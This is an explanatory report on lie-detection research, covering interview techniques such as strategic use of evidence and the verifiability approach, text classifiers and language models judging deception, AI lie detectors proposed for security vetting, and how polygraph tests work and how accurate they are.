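Suppose the interviewer has a door log showing that the technician's pass opened the locked room at 6:40. If she shows him the log first, he can say that he went in to leave a note for a colleague. So she doesn't mention it and asks him to describe his evening. He says he was in the canteen the whole time. She asks whether he went upstairs and whether he lent anyone his pass, and he answers no to both. She then shows him the log and asks him to explain it.

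Sandham (2020), in *Improving professional observers veracity judgments*, explains that the order of the questions matters because liars and honest people approach an interview differently, although both want to be believed. A guilty person who doesn't know what evidence exists tends to avoid or deny anything incriminating, and so contradicts the evidence, while an innocent person is usually forthcoming. According to *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions in a fictitious criminal case*, showing the evidence at the start gives a guilty suspect the chance to build a story around it. Suppose an interviewer has evidence that a technician entered an upstairs room. If she asks about going upstairs before revealing that evidence, he will probably mention the visit if his reason for it was harmless.

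Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested the method in 2006 with 82 police trainees, each of whom interviewed one volunteer playing a suspect. Trainees who had learned the method correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in 85.4 percent of cases, compared with 56.1 percent for untrained ones. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, as the method's designers intended.

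The percentages correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 41 for trained interviewers and 23 out of 41 for untrained ones. With so few interviews, the trained group's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 72 and 93 percent. Even 72 percent would be a real improvement on untrained interviewers. But the method worked because the interviewers had relevant evidence to withhold, and the result does not mean that the trainees had become better at reading people.

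Ahlgren studied whether people can learn the technique by questioning computer-generated suspects in a fictional terrorism case. Half of the 40 participants received training, and they were better at recognising truthful suspects. The software controlled the suspects' behaviour based on earlier research, so the experiment tested the interviewers' skill, not whether real liars behave that way.

A liar who knows the method can try to defeat it by offering an innocent explanation early. For example, the technician might mention the note before anyone asks about the room. But he has to guess which facts the interviewer has, and if she has no log, he has revealed that he was at the scene.

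An innocent person can also contradict the evidence. He may have forgotten a brief visit to the room, or be hiding an affair with a colleague who works there. A contradiction is a good reason to ask more questions, but it does not prove that he took the report.

### The verifiability approach

Without a door log, the interviewer can still look at whether the technician offers details she can check. She warns him that she will check his statement and asks him to write down everything he did. He writes that he paid for soup by card just after six, sat with Ana from accounts until half past, and then moved to the window, where it was cold and smelled of bleach. The interviewer could check the payment and ask Ana, but she could not check the cold or the smell. If he were lying, he might give only vivid details that she could not check, such as that the soup was too salty, the radiator was rattling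 and he dropped his spoon.

According to *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021), liars want to give details because details sound honest, but they fear that an investigator will use them to expose the lie. Their safest option is therefore to give details that nobody can check.

Coders count the details of place, time and perception in a statement, then decide which are verifiable. A detail counts as verifiable if it concerns something the interviewee did with an identifiable person, something an identifiable person witnessed, or something a camera, bank card or telephone may have recorded. The coders normally don't check whether the details are true. The warning that details may be checked is meant to help honest people more than liars, because honest people can respond by adding details that a check would confirm.

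Two meta-analyses found that truth-tellers gave moderately more verifiable details than liars. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer, 2021) found a difference of *d* = 0.49 across 28 comparisons. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena and Caso, 2021) found a difference of *g* = 0.42 in the number of verifiable details and *g* = 0.49 in their share of all details.

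Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, calculate that a *g* of 0.49 corresponds to an accuracy of 59.7 percent when half the statements are lies. They assume that liars' and truth-tellers' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and they place the cutoff halfway between the two averages. Because the curves overlap, about four in ten liars and four in ten truth-tellers are misclassified.

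### Why early results were too good

The first test of the warning, by Galit Nahari and colleagues in 2014, found a much larger difference. Truth-tellers gave an average of 18 verifiable details and liars gave 7, a *d* of 1.14. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 people at a Dutch university. They told 34 to steal and copy an exam paper and the other 38 to go about their normal business on campus for 15 minutes. They then accused everyone of the theft, gave the warning and asked for a written alibi. Truth-tellers again gave more verifiable details, but the *d* was 0.49, less than half the original.

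Counting every detail, verifiable or not, worked better, separating the two groups with a *d* of 0.80. It had also worked better in the original experiment. Deciding which details were verifiable therefore seems to have weakened the test. At the time, at least one of the approach's three inventors had co-authored each of the 13 published reports on it, so independent checks were badly needed.

Results often shrink in this way. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show how small studies and selective publication can make signs of lying look much stronger than they are. Suppose the true *d* for some sign is 0.2, and many studies each test it on 30 liars and 30 truth-tellers. A study of that size needs an observed *d* of about 0.52 to reach statistical significance. If journals publish only the significant results, every published study that finds the expected effect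 will report it as at least two and a half times its true size.

The Dutch replication confirmed the approach's main prediction, and the difference of 0.49 is larger than those for most signs of lying. Palena and Caso saw good potential in the approach but wanted replications and field studies. The evidence supports a real difference between groups, but that difference is too small to decide whether one person is lying.

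### Judging by detail alone

If the total amount of detail is the better measure, an interviewer may not need to code anything. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed rating how detailed a statement is and ignoring everything else, including the speaker's manner, and tested this rule in nine studies.

In two of these studies, some judges read alibis and decided freely how honest each one was, while others rated only how detailed it was. The researchers averaged the ratings for each alibi and applied a cutoff from the other study. The free judgements classified 50 to 52 percent of the alibis correctly, and the detail ratings 65 to 67 percent.

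The most realistic test involved live interviews with 23 honest people and 21 liars. Four interviewers scored each account from 0 to 10 for detail and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They were right about 91 percent of the honest people and 67 percent of the liars. Liars were therefore about 7 times as likely as honest people to be judged to be lying, but this estimate is based on only 44 people.

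Most people would not think of this rule themselves. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people how liars' statements differ from honest ones. About 35 percent thought liars give less detail, and 37 percent thought they give more. People with more accurate beliefs about these differences rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14) but were no better at doubting false ones.

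The nine studies tested the rule under favourable conditions. Honest participants were describing recent events and willing to talk about them, and the liars were following instructions. In the first four studies, trained coders had also confirmed that the honest statements contained more of the relevant detail. The studies therefore show that untrained people can notice a difference in detail when there is one, but they do not show how often such a difference occurs in real interviews.

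Later tests found a smaller benefit from judging detail alone. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated two of the studies with 549 people. Judges who rated only detail and had a fixed cutoff were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for judges who considered four features, including detail. The original gap was 7 percentage points. Without a fixed cutoff, judges who used only detail were right 62.4 percent of the time, slightly less often than those who used all four features.

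In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested the rule on 505 written stories about personal experiences. The liars had read a short summary of someone else's real experience and pretended it was their own. Judges who used the rule did better than chance, but the AUC was only 0.58, compared with about 0.72 in the two alibi studies. The AUC may be lower partly because the study averaged about 3 ratings per story instead of 10 or more, and averaging fewer ratings removes less of the judges' individual error. It may also be lower because the liars started with true material, as many real liars do.

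In the three experiments of *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* (2024), judges who used the rule were more accurate than those who judged freely. But body language could still mislead them when honest speakers looked away and liars kept eye contact.

A liar who knows that judges look for detail can add it. When Kleinberg and colleagues had false stories rewritten to appeal to such judges, the judges did no better than chance.

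The table puts the main results on a common scale. It assumes that each method is equally accurate with liars and with truth-tellers.

| Method and source | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive approach, human judges, corrected (Mac Giolla and Luke) | 55% | 1.2 |
| Verifiability approach (Loconte and colleagues) | 60% | 1.5 |
| Detail alone, with a fixed cutoff (Zickfeld and Elbæk) | 67% | 2.0 |
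| Cognitive approach, judges told what to look for (Mac Giolla and Luke) | 76% | 3.1 |
| Strategic use of evidence, trained police (2006 experiment) | 85% | 5.8 |

The highest figure comes from a single experiment, and the studies used different material, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Loconte and colleagues suggest that methods based on what people say may generally be limited to 70 to 75 percent accuracy.

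### What a clearance interviewer can use

Most of this research concerns police interviews about a crime. Aldert Vrij, who helped develop the cognitive approach, notes that intelligence interviews differ from these in several ways. *Scientific Interrogation* (2025) states that strategic use of evidence also improves accuracy in job interviews and security screening, but supports this with the 85.4 percent accuracy of police trainees, who knew which event they were investigating.

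The clearance process already includes a form of strategic use of evidence, because the engineer answers her questionnaire before the investigator compares it with credit and police records. If the records show a loan that she left out, the investigator could ask her to describe all her borrowing before mentioning the loan. If she names it at once, she probably forgot it on the form, but if she denies having any other debts, she may be hiding it. The interview can help separate a mistake from a lie, but only about something the records have already revealed.

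The broadest screening questions give an interviewer even less to check. If the engineer has never revealed a secret, her honest answer is "no", and she cannot make it more detailed. She has no particular hour to recount backwards, and the interviewer has no one like Ana to telephone. The detail rule works only if truth-tellers can describe a particular event, as Verschuere, Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

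Two further findings suggest that looking for verifiable details may work less well in vetting. Liars and truth-tellers differed substantially more when the statement was a suspect's alibi, which applicants rarely have to give. They differed less when they had an incentive to seem credible, as every applicant does.

A liar may also need to change very little of a true story. Loconte and colleagues point out that real lies are often embedded in otherwise accurate accounts. If the engineer met a foreign intelligence officer for dinner during a holiday in Vienna, she can truthfully describe the flights, the hotel and the museums, and leave out the dinner. Her account would still contain many verifiable details, and an honest applicant who says little, or who took the trip nine years ago, could seem less truthful than she does.

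Interviewers also need to know how much detail is enough. A cutoff of 6 out of 10 worked for students describing something they had just done, but it may not suit a 50-year-old describing her finances. An agency that wanted to use a cutoff would have to set it using interviews with its own applicants, including some it knew to be lying.

The methods can still help when the applicant describes specific events, such as a foreign trip or why she left a job. An investigator can ask open questions, encourage her to say more and request names and dates. Unlike the coders in the experiments, he can then check those details. Calling the colleague who supposedly stayed at her hotel provides much better evidence than counting the colleagues she mentioned.

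### Lies about intentions

Agencies also want to know what applicants plan to do. Researchers have studied lies about plans mainly with travellers, because it is easy to ask someone at a port or airport to lie about a journey.

In one experiment, researchers told ferry passengers either to describe their real travel plans or to lie about them. Truth-tellers mentioned specific times more often than liars. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* (Kleinberg, 2018) used nearly the same setting, questions and analysis but found no such difference. The replication had a 77 percent chance of detecting the expected effect, somewhat below the usual standard, but a further statistical analysis favoured there being no effect.

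The verifiability approach has given a more encouraging result. PsyPost describes an experiment in which interviewers questioned 399 travellers at an international airport without knowing which half were lying about their plans. Truth-tellers gave more verifiable details, as the approach predicts. However, Palena and Caso found that the size of the difference depends on whether a statement concerns an event, so results from alibis may not apply to plans.

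An honest traveller has already made arrangements she can mention, such as a hotel booking or a friend who will meet her, but a promise to protect secrets for the next thirty years involves no arrangements that an interviewer could ask about.

These methods are more likely to catch someone who applies in order to spy, because he already intends to spy when he is interviewed. An interviewer could ask him how he first heard of the agency, whom he consulted before applying and what other jobs he considered. A foreign intelligence service would probably prepare him for some of these questions. But he may also be hiding things he has already done. Glenn Shriver, for example, was taking Chinese money when he applied to the CIA. An investigator could have asked him how he was supporting himself and then checked the answer.

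## Can software detect lies in what people say?

In published tests, software that sorts written or transcribed statements into truths and lies is right about 74 percent of the time when half the statements are lies. People relying on their own judgement are right about 54 percent of the time. But researchers have tested most of these programs only on statements from the same collection used to train them, and the most common subject of the studies is fake online reviews.

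### How a classifier learns

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here "true" and "lie". Its developers start with statements already labeled as one or the other. They convert each statement into numbers, for example by counting certain words or the places and times it names. A learning algorithm then finds the combination of numbers that best separates the lies from the truths. Newer classifiers build on language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can also represent what a word means in context.

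Developers have to test a program on statements it wasn't trained on, because a program that had memorised its examples would score well on them and fail on anything new. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 4,542 written statements and tested it on another 505. It labelled 78 percent of the 505 correctly, with an AUC of 0.86.

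The accuracy of the labels depends on the method that produced them. If volunteers describe a video or commit a mock crime, researchers can check every statement against what happened. More often, researchers tell some volunteers to lie about their lives and trust them to do it. A volunteer asked to invent a story may take most of it from a real memory without the researchers knowing.

Other researchers infer which statements are lies. One widely used collection of court testimony relies on trial outcomes, so an innocent defendant who told the truth and was convicted would be labeled a liar. Some studies use the impressions of people who read the statements. A classifier trained on those impressions learns what sounds dishonest to readers, who are poor judges of honesty.

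### What 25 years of research found

The 74 percent comes from the October 2026 review by Loconte and colleagues, the largest so far, which covers 289 reports and 6,136 classifiers. They could pool 3,653 of the classifiers, whose accuracy averaged 74.4 percent, plus or minus about three points. If a classifier is equally accurate with liars and truth-tellers, this average gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9.

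Only 36 of the 289 reports, about 12 percent, used labels that researchers could fully verify. A quarter used the same collections of hotel reviews, with genuine reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers. A classifier can score well on these by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying.

The review also estimates how much accuracy changed with the way researchers built and tested their classifiers, adjusting for the other differences between studies.

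| Feature of the study | Compared with | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online experiment | Experiment in person | +18.5 |
| Volunteers told to lie, statements not checkable | Checkable statements | +5.7 |
| Labels inferred from evidence such as verdicts | Checkable statements | −5.2 |
| Tested on a different dataset | Tested on other parts of the same dataset | −4.7 |
| Language model trained further on labelled lies | Older statistical methods | +3.5 |
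| Large language model, mostly just given instructions | Older statistical methods | −1.2 |

These adjusted figures are rough. For labels based on readers' impressions, the same analysis predicts 13 percent accuracy, far worse than guessing. Loconte and colleagues attribute this to such labels occurring almost entirely in one kind of dataset, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the labels from those of the data.

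Classifiers' performance fell by an average of 4.7 points on new data, but in earlier studies that the review cites, classifiers trained to spot false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about intentions. Only 24 percent of the 6,136 classifiers had been tested on an independent dataset. An agency would therefore have little reason to trust a classifier trained on hotel reviews to assess an applicant's account of her foreign contacts.

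Classifiers also performed poorly when lies and truths were unequal in number. When 90 percent of the statements belonged to one class, their average accuracy was about 84 percent by the review's estimate. A program that ignored the text and always gave the more common answer would be right 90 percent of the time, so the classifiers made more mistakes in total. They could still be useful, because such a program would never catch a liar if lies were the rarer class.

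### Large language models

The poor result for large language models, the kind behind chatbots, comes from only 12 reports, all from before 2026. In most of them, researchers asked a general-purpose model to judge whether people were lying, without training it on examples of lies.

A later experiment of this kind found that language models were about as accurate as unaided people. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements from five published datasets. The instructions described one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the runs the models also received passages from that theory's main publications. Accuracy was 54.5 percent with the passages and 54.6 percent without them.

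Changing the theory in the instructions mainly changed how often the models labelled statements true. The share was 88 percent when the instructions described truth-default theory, which holds that people are usually honest, and 32 percent when they described the verifiability approach. Average accuracy ranged only from 51 to 59 percent. Some training courses for human judges also mainly change how often the judges believe people.

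Results also depend heavily on the material. Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which language models reached nearly 80 percent on court testimony but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Stronger models than these four were available by late 2026, and models trained on labelled lies might do better too.

### Is there a ceiling?

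Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent, mainly because unrelated methods reach about the same figure. Two systems for scoring the content of a statement by hand reach about 70 percent, and the cognitive approach to interviewing reaches 71 percent. The average has not risen in twenty-five years, even though the software has improved.

That agreement is weaker than it looks. The 71 percent estimate for the cognitive approach is disputed, and Mac Giolla and Luke's later analysis put the figure at 55 percent. Researchers have also often tested hand-scoring systems on the same statements they used to develop them, which makes the systems look more accurate than they are. The 74 percent is an average over thousands of classifiers, good and bad, so some scored higher.

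Bad labels could create a false ceiling. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, at random, and that a classifier is really right with probability *a*. It will agree with the labels in a proportion *m* of cases:

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to be 90 percent accurate. A classifier that appears to be 74.4 percent accurate is really right about 80 percent of the time if one label in ten is wrong, and about 91 percent of the time if one in five is wrong.

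But classifiers did slightly worse on statements that researchers could check, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Other weaknesses in the data make accuracy look too high, as the hotel reviews do. For in-person experiments, which most resemble an interview, the adjusted estimate is only 62 percent, with an uncertainty range of 45 to 76 percent. Those datasets are usually small, so the low figure may reflect too little training data rather than too little information in what people said.

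The review therefore shows how well current methods do on current datasets, but not how much language can reveal. A better test would use several thousand statements about events that the researchers had recorded, from people with a real reason to lie. Researchers could train classifiers on more and more of the statements and test each one on new speakers. If accuracy levelled off at about the same point for every type of classifier, and the same happened with other datasets of this quality, the limit would probably lie in the language. If accuracy kept rising past 75 percent, the limit came from the old datasets.

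Loconte and colleagues propose combining existing datasets into one large multilingual collection and training a general model of deception on it. That would address the shortage of data, but the old labelling errors would remain.

Any limit would also depend on the kind of lie. Almost two-thirds of the reports were about invented accounts, so they provide little evidence about omissions, plain denials or small changes to a true story.

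### How people respond to the software

An agency would probably give a classifier's verdict to an investigator rather than act on it automatically. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested this arrangement with 373 people. Each read ten statements, half of them false, about events such as car accidents and operations, and saw a verdict on each from what they thought was an AI lie detector. The researchers had invented the verdicts, making them 89 percent accurate for one group and 54 percent accurate for the other. They told participants the detector's accuracy and its confidence in each verdict.

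People who used the better detector reached an AUC of only 0.76, while the detector alone reached 0.90, so they would have done much better by copying its answers. People who used the poor detector scored 0.57 and the detector alone scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

People mainly resisted the detector's accusations. On a 100-point scale, users of the better detector moved its "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points towards "true", but its "true" verdicts only 3 points towards "lie". They moved furthest from the accusations made with the most confidence, although most of the detector's accusations were correct. Even in this group, the average participant thought they had performed slightly better than the detector.

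The researchers interpret this as an aversion to confident accusations, but part of it may come from the scale, because someone who ignored the detector and believed most statements would also end up furthest from its most confident accusations. Under either explanation, the participants disregarded good advice.

Loconte and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with mixed results. In 2021, Kleinberg and Verschuere let people adjust or overrule a classifier that was 69 percent accurate, and the combined accuracy fell to chance. In 2024, von Schenk and colleagues found that people who chose to consult a lie-detection algorithm were more likely to follow it when it flagged a statement as a lie than people who were shown its results automatically. Investigators may therefore trust the software too much when they choose to consult it and ignore it when they are required to use it.

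These results don't show that investigators should defer to the software. No one has shown that a real classifier can be right 89 percent of the time in clearance interviews. The participants also had only the text, so they had little basis for overruling a good detector, whereas an investigator may have bank records or a witness that the software did not take into account.

Liars can also adapt their wording to the software. Pfründer and colleagues asked people and a language model to rewrite statements so that the team's classifier would mislabel them. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.59 after people's rewriting and to 0.77 after the language model's. The true effect was larger than the drop in these figures, because the researchers chose statements that the classifier had labelled correctly and with high confidence. The writers had more time and help than an applicant answering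 questions aloud, so the result applies more directly to written questionnaires.

### Voices, faces and polygraph charts

Other software analyses how people speak, look or react. Verdict, a business magazine, describes a system called AVATAR in which an electronic interviewer asks questions while cameras and sensors record the person's face, voice, body and eyes. An algorithm then looks for signs of lying.

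The signs of lying are weak. Liars' voices are slightly higher on average, for example, but a random liar has a higher voice than a random truth-teller only about 56 percent of the time. Measuring pitch more precisely would help only if earlier researchers had measured it badly. Software could combine many weak signs, but its makers would have to show that the combination works on people whose data wasn't used to develop it.

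A critic quoted by The Intercept (2023) objected that a program that detects emotion may be detecting an honest person's fear of not being believed. Warner, defending polygraph and eye-movement tests in the same article, replied that examiners could not tell liars from truth-tellers if lying and bodily changes were uncorrelated. That is true, but a real correlation can still be too weak to justify a decision about one person.

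Software that scores polygraph charts gives the same chart the same score every time, unlike human examiners, but that does not make the chart a better guide to lying. Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the National Research Council's polygraph committee, said in Nextgov's *DOE reduces use of polygraph technology* (2006) that "the computer isn't fixing the physiology".

The Pentagon has pursued such technology for years. According to The Intercept (2015), an Army project called RED-FLAG, meant to work like a polygraph without touching the person, never got beyond development. DCSA, which runs most federal background investigations, told Biometric Update that it had been evaluating commercial eye-movement tests because Congress required it to.

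*Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DCSA has asked for $30.3 million over five years for its latest plan, Polygraph Next. The money would go towards sensors that work at a distance and machine-learning software to score their readings, which the agency wants to use to vet staff and find insider threats. Congress had not approved the money by late September 2026. One company's earlier prototype measures heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and another's tracks head movement, skin temperature and pore activity.

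The Pentagon's plans for other kinds of AI are less clear. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports that declassified slides and earlier official statements described tools that would estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, and that the work was still under way in July. After she asked about critics' concerns, DCSA said at the end of September that its current polygraph research did not include generative AI, large language models, or the analysis of voices and facial expressions. It added that it would keep watching those technologies for possible later use.

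That statement does not rule out machine-learning scoring, which the budget request mentions. DCSA also did not address the slides' other models, which researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language.

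## How do the two main polygraph tests work, and how accurate are they?

When an examiner asks about one known event, both main polygraph tests distinguish guilty people from innocent ones far better than unaided listeners can. In the middle half of acceptable studies, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. Accuracy is probably lower in real investigations, though researchers disagree about how much. The comparison question test is the more widely used of the two, but its theoretical basis is weaker.

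### What the machine records

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweating. The person being tested answers only yes-or-no questions. Older machines drew each measurement with a pen on moving paper, and examiners still call the record a chart.

Lying can change these measurements, but so can fear, guilt, anger and excitement. People also differ in how strongly they react, so examiners can learn little from the size of a single reaction. They therefore compare each person's reactions to different questions.

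The oldest method, the relevant-irrelevant test, compares a person's reactions to an accusatory question, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", and a neutral one, such as "Is today Monday?" Even an innocent person might well find the accusatory question more upsetting. The National Research Council reported in 2003 that polygraph researchers generally considered this test outmoded, although the National Security Agency still used it for screening. The two main tests use better comparisons.

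### The comparison question test

Suppose a gold watch disappears from a jeweller's stockroom. The police suspect a shop assistant who has a key, and he agrees to take a polygraph test.

The examiner begins with an interview, which may last from 30 minutes to more than two hours. She explains the procedure, asks about the examinee's health and reviews the questions with him. She may also give a demonstration, in which he picks a number between three and seven, denies having picked each one, and then sees how the chart revealed his choice. The demonstration, which sometimes involves a trick, is meant to convince him that the machine will detect any lie.

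She then attaches the sensors and asks three kinds of question:

- Relevant questions concern the theft, such as "Did you take the watch from the stockroom?"
- Comparison questions concern other wrongdoing, such as "Did you ever steal from someone who trusted you?"
- Neutral questions, such as "Is today Friday?", provide a break. One usually comes first, because people tend to react to the first question whatever it is about.

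In the probable-lie version of the test, the examiner presents the comparison questions so that the examinee will answer "no", which is untrue for most people. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the examinee to answer "no" even though both know it is a lie. A test usually has three relevant and three comparison questions, and the examiner repeats the series several times.

To score the charts, the examiner compares the subject's reaction to each relevant question with his reaction to a nearby comparison question. On a common seven-point scale, she gives +3 if the comparison question produced a much stronger reaction, −3 if the relevant question did, and 0 if the reactions were about equal. With three relevant questions, three bodily measures and three repetitions, she would add up 27 scores. With cutoffs of +6 and −6, a total of +9 would be a pass, −9 a fail and +2 inconclusive.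 After a fail, she would normally question him further.

Software can also score polygraph tests. *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* describes two older programs, PolyScore and CPS, which remove disturbances caused by movement, measure features of each reaction and combine those measurements in a statistical model. In 2003 the National Research Council found that such programs had not been shown to be more accurate than traditional scoring.

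Numerical scoring makes examiners more consistent, but it may not make them impartial. *Believing Is Seeing (2018)*, an article in a polygraph journal, concludes that the evidence does not support the belief that scoring systems protect examiners from bias. An examiner who already thinks the person being tested is guilty may also ask questions differently, which can change the chart. A second examiner who scored the chart without knowing the case could not undo that effect.

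### Would an innocent person worry more about the comparison questions?

The test assumes that the comparison questions should trouble an innocent person more than the relevant ones. If the assistant did not take the watch, he is telling the truth about it but probably lying about past thefts. If he did take it, the relevant questions threaten him more.

But an innocent suspect can easily tell which questions are dangerous. He could lose his job and his freedom over a wrong verdict about the watch, while nobody will prosecute him for a childhood theft. Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, calls the test's assumptions implausible and says they bias it against innocent people. The National Research Council agreed that someone who expects a false accusation could react strongly to the relevant questions every time. The problem is clearer in the directed-lie version, because the suspect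 has little reason to worry about a lie the examiner told him to tell.

Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) make the strongest recent defence of the comparison question test in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*. They argue that the test does not depend on fear, because it also works in experiments where volunteers gain or lose nothing by the result. They favour theories based on attention and mental effort, which hold that innocent people concentrate on the comparison questions and guilty people on the relevant ones. They admit that researchers have not designed studies to test these theories, but point out that doctors used aspirin for a century without fully knowing how it worked.

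The experiments show that the test can work without fear. They are much weaker evidence of how often frightened innocent people fail, because innocent volunteers have nothing to be frightened of. The comparison with aspirin is also weak, because doctors can see whether aspirin helps the patients who need it, but examiners often never learn whether a suspect was lying. Without that feedback, a tested explanation of why the test works is one of the few grounds for trusting the result.

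### The concealed information test

In the concealed information test, the examiner avoids the problem by trying to find out whether the assistant recognises details that only the thief and the investigators know, rather than asking whether he is guilty.

Suppose the owner had moved the watch to a shoebox that morning. In one question, the examiner asks whether the watch was in a drawer, a suitcase, a shoebox, a biscuit tin or a coat pocket. The assistant answers "no" to each, whether or not he is guilty. The examiner asks four more questions like this, perhaps about what the thief knocked over and what he left behind.

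If the assistant knows nothing about the theft, each of the five options is equally likely to produce his strongest reaction. The chance that the true one does so is 1 in 5 for one question. For all five questions it is

(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125, or about 0.03 percent.

A thief might not react most strongly to the true detail on every question, so an examiner would usually accept less than a perfect score. For illustration, the table uses a rate of 70 percent for how often the thief reacts most strongly to the true detail.

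| True details that must produce the strongest reaction | Chance that an uninformed person fails | Chance that the thief fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 0.03% | 17% |
| At least 4 | 0.7% | 53% |
| At least 3 | 5.8% | 84% |

The test relies on the orienting response, the body's reaction to something new or significant. *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition in Concealed Information* describes how people who recognise a detail tend to sweat more, breathe less deeply or more slowly, and have a slower heartbeat. Trying to suppress the reaction may add to these changes.

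A frightened innocent person is much better off in this test than in a comparison question test. He doesn't know which option is true, so his fear should affect his reactions to all five equally. For the same reason, an examiner can calculate the chance of a false accusation in advance, provided the options seem equally plausible to an innocent person. If the shoebox were the only surprising place on the list, innocent people might react to it too. Investigators can check for this by trying the questions on people who know nothing about the case.

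The calculation also assumes that the thief remembers the details and that innocent people have not heard them. If he never noticed two of the five, his chance of failing at the three-detail cutoff falls from 84 to 51 percent. If an innocent colleague has heard three of the details from the owner and reacts to them as the thief would, her chance of failing rises from 6 to 51 percent.

Japan is the only country where police use this test widely. In a burglary investigation, an examiner there might ask whether the intruder used the front entrance, the kitchen door, a bathroom window, the balcony or a second-floor room. According to Honts and colleagues, 80 to 100 examiners carry out about 5,000 tests a year. Japanese police investigated 817,338 crimes in 2018, so they could have used the test in at most about 0.6 percent of them.

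Honts and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that the test is seldom practical. They add that researchers have no good theory of which details criminals remember, and that many guilty people passed the test in the existing field studies. These problems seriously limit the test's usefulness, but it may still be accurate in the few cases it suits.

### What the studies found

The National Research Council searched for every study of polygraph accuracy and found 194, of which 57 met its minimum scientific standards and reported usable figures. It rated 18 percent of those 57 as good for internal design and 9 percent as good for relevance to real use.

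Fifty of the 57 studies were done in laboratories, mostly with volunteers who had committed a mock crime. They provided 52 sets of results from 3,099 examinations, with a median AUC of 0.86. The other seven studies used real criminal cases and had a median of 0.89. In the National Research Council's laboratory comparison of the two tests, the median was 0.88 for the concealed information test and 0.85 for the comparison question test, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

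An AUC of 0.86 means that the test correctly classifies about 78 percent of both guilty and innocent people, if their scores follow bell curves of equal width and the cutoff treats the two groups alike. A guilty person is then about 3.5 times as likely to fail as an innocent one (the likelihood ratio). Suppose five assistants had a key to the stockroom, and the police think each is equally likely to be the thief. If one of them fails the test, the chance that he is the thief rises from 20 to about 47 percent. This can help an investigator decide where to look next, but the assistant who failed is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

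At a cutoff where about 10 percent of innocent people failed, the share of guilty people who failed ranged from 43 to 100 percent across studies. The Council found that the studies' size, quality and funding explained little of this variation. It also found no sign that the tests had become more accurate over the years.

The Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It could not estimate how much the published figures overstate accuracy in real use. Medical tests similarly seldom do as well in ordinary clinics as in the studies that introduced them, where researchers use clear-cut cases and expert staff. Deliberate attempts to beat a polygraph test can lower its accuracy further.

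Higher stakes might make real tests either more or less accurate than experiments. A thief who faces prison may react more strongly to the relevant questions than a volunteer who risks losing a small prize, but so may an innocent suspect. The Council found that neither theory nor the available data settled the question.

### Newer reviews and their authors

Researchers have published many more studies since 2003. Honts and colleagues collected 138 sets of results for the comparison question test, covering 11,053 decisions, and could use 135 of them to calculate an overall effect. They found a correlation of 0.69 between the truth and the examiner's verdict, counting inconclusive results as halfway between a pass and a fail, and converted this to an AUC of 0.91.

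They deliberately included studies that earlier reviewers had considered poor, and say this makes their estimate conservative. It may not, because poor methods can raise an accuracy figure as well as lower it.

The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, commissioned an earlier review. Gougler, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, found that examiners were right 87 percent of the time and reached no conclusion in about 13 percent of examinations. The researchers judged the evidence insufficient to support claims of "perfect or near-perfect accuracy".

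Studies of two techniques reported accuracy above 99 percent, but the developers of both techniques had taken part in the research. For one technique, the reviewers at first received data only for cases that the scorers had judged correctly. In a study of the other, the researchers removed one of six truthful participants because he made a false confession, and then reported perfect accuracy. Gougler and colleagues left both techniques out of their overall accuracy figure.

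Many researchers on both sides of the debate have a professional interest in it. Honts and Handler are licensed examiners who appear as expert witnesses. Handler edits the journal that published many of the studies, worked for the lie-detection company Converus, and also co-wrote the association's review. Thurber declared no conflict of interest. Gershon Ben-Shakhar, one of the critics, has long studied the rival concealed information test.

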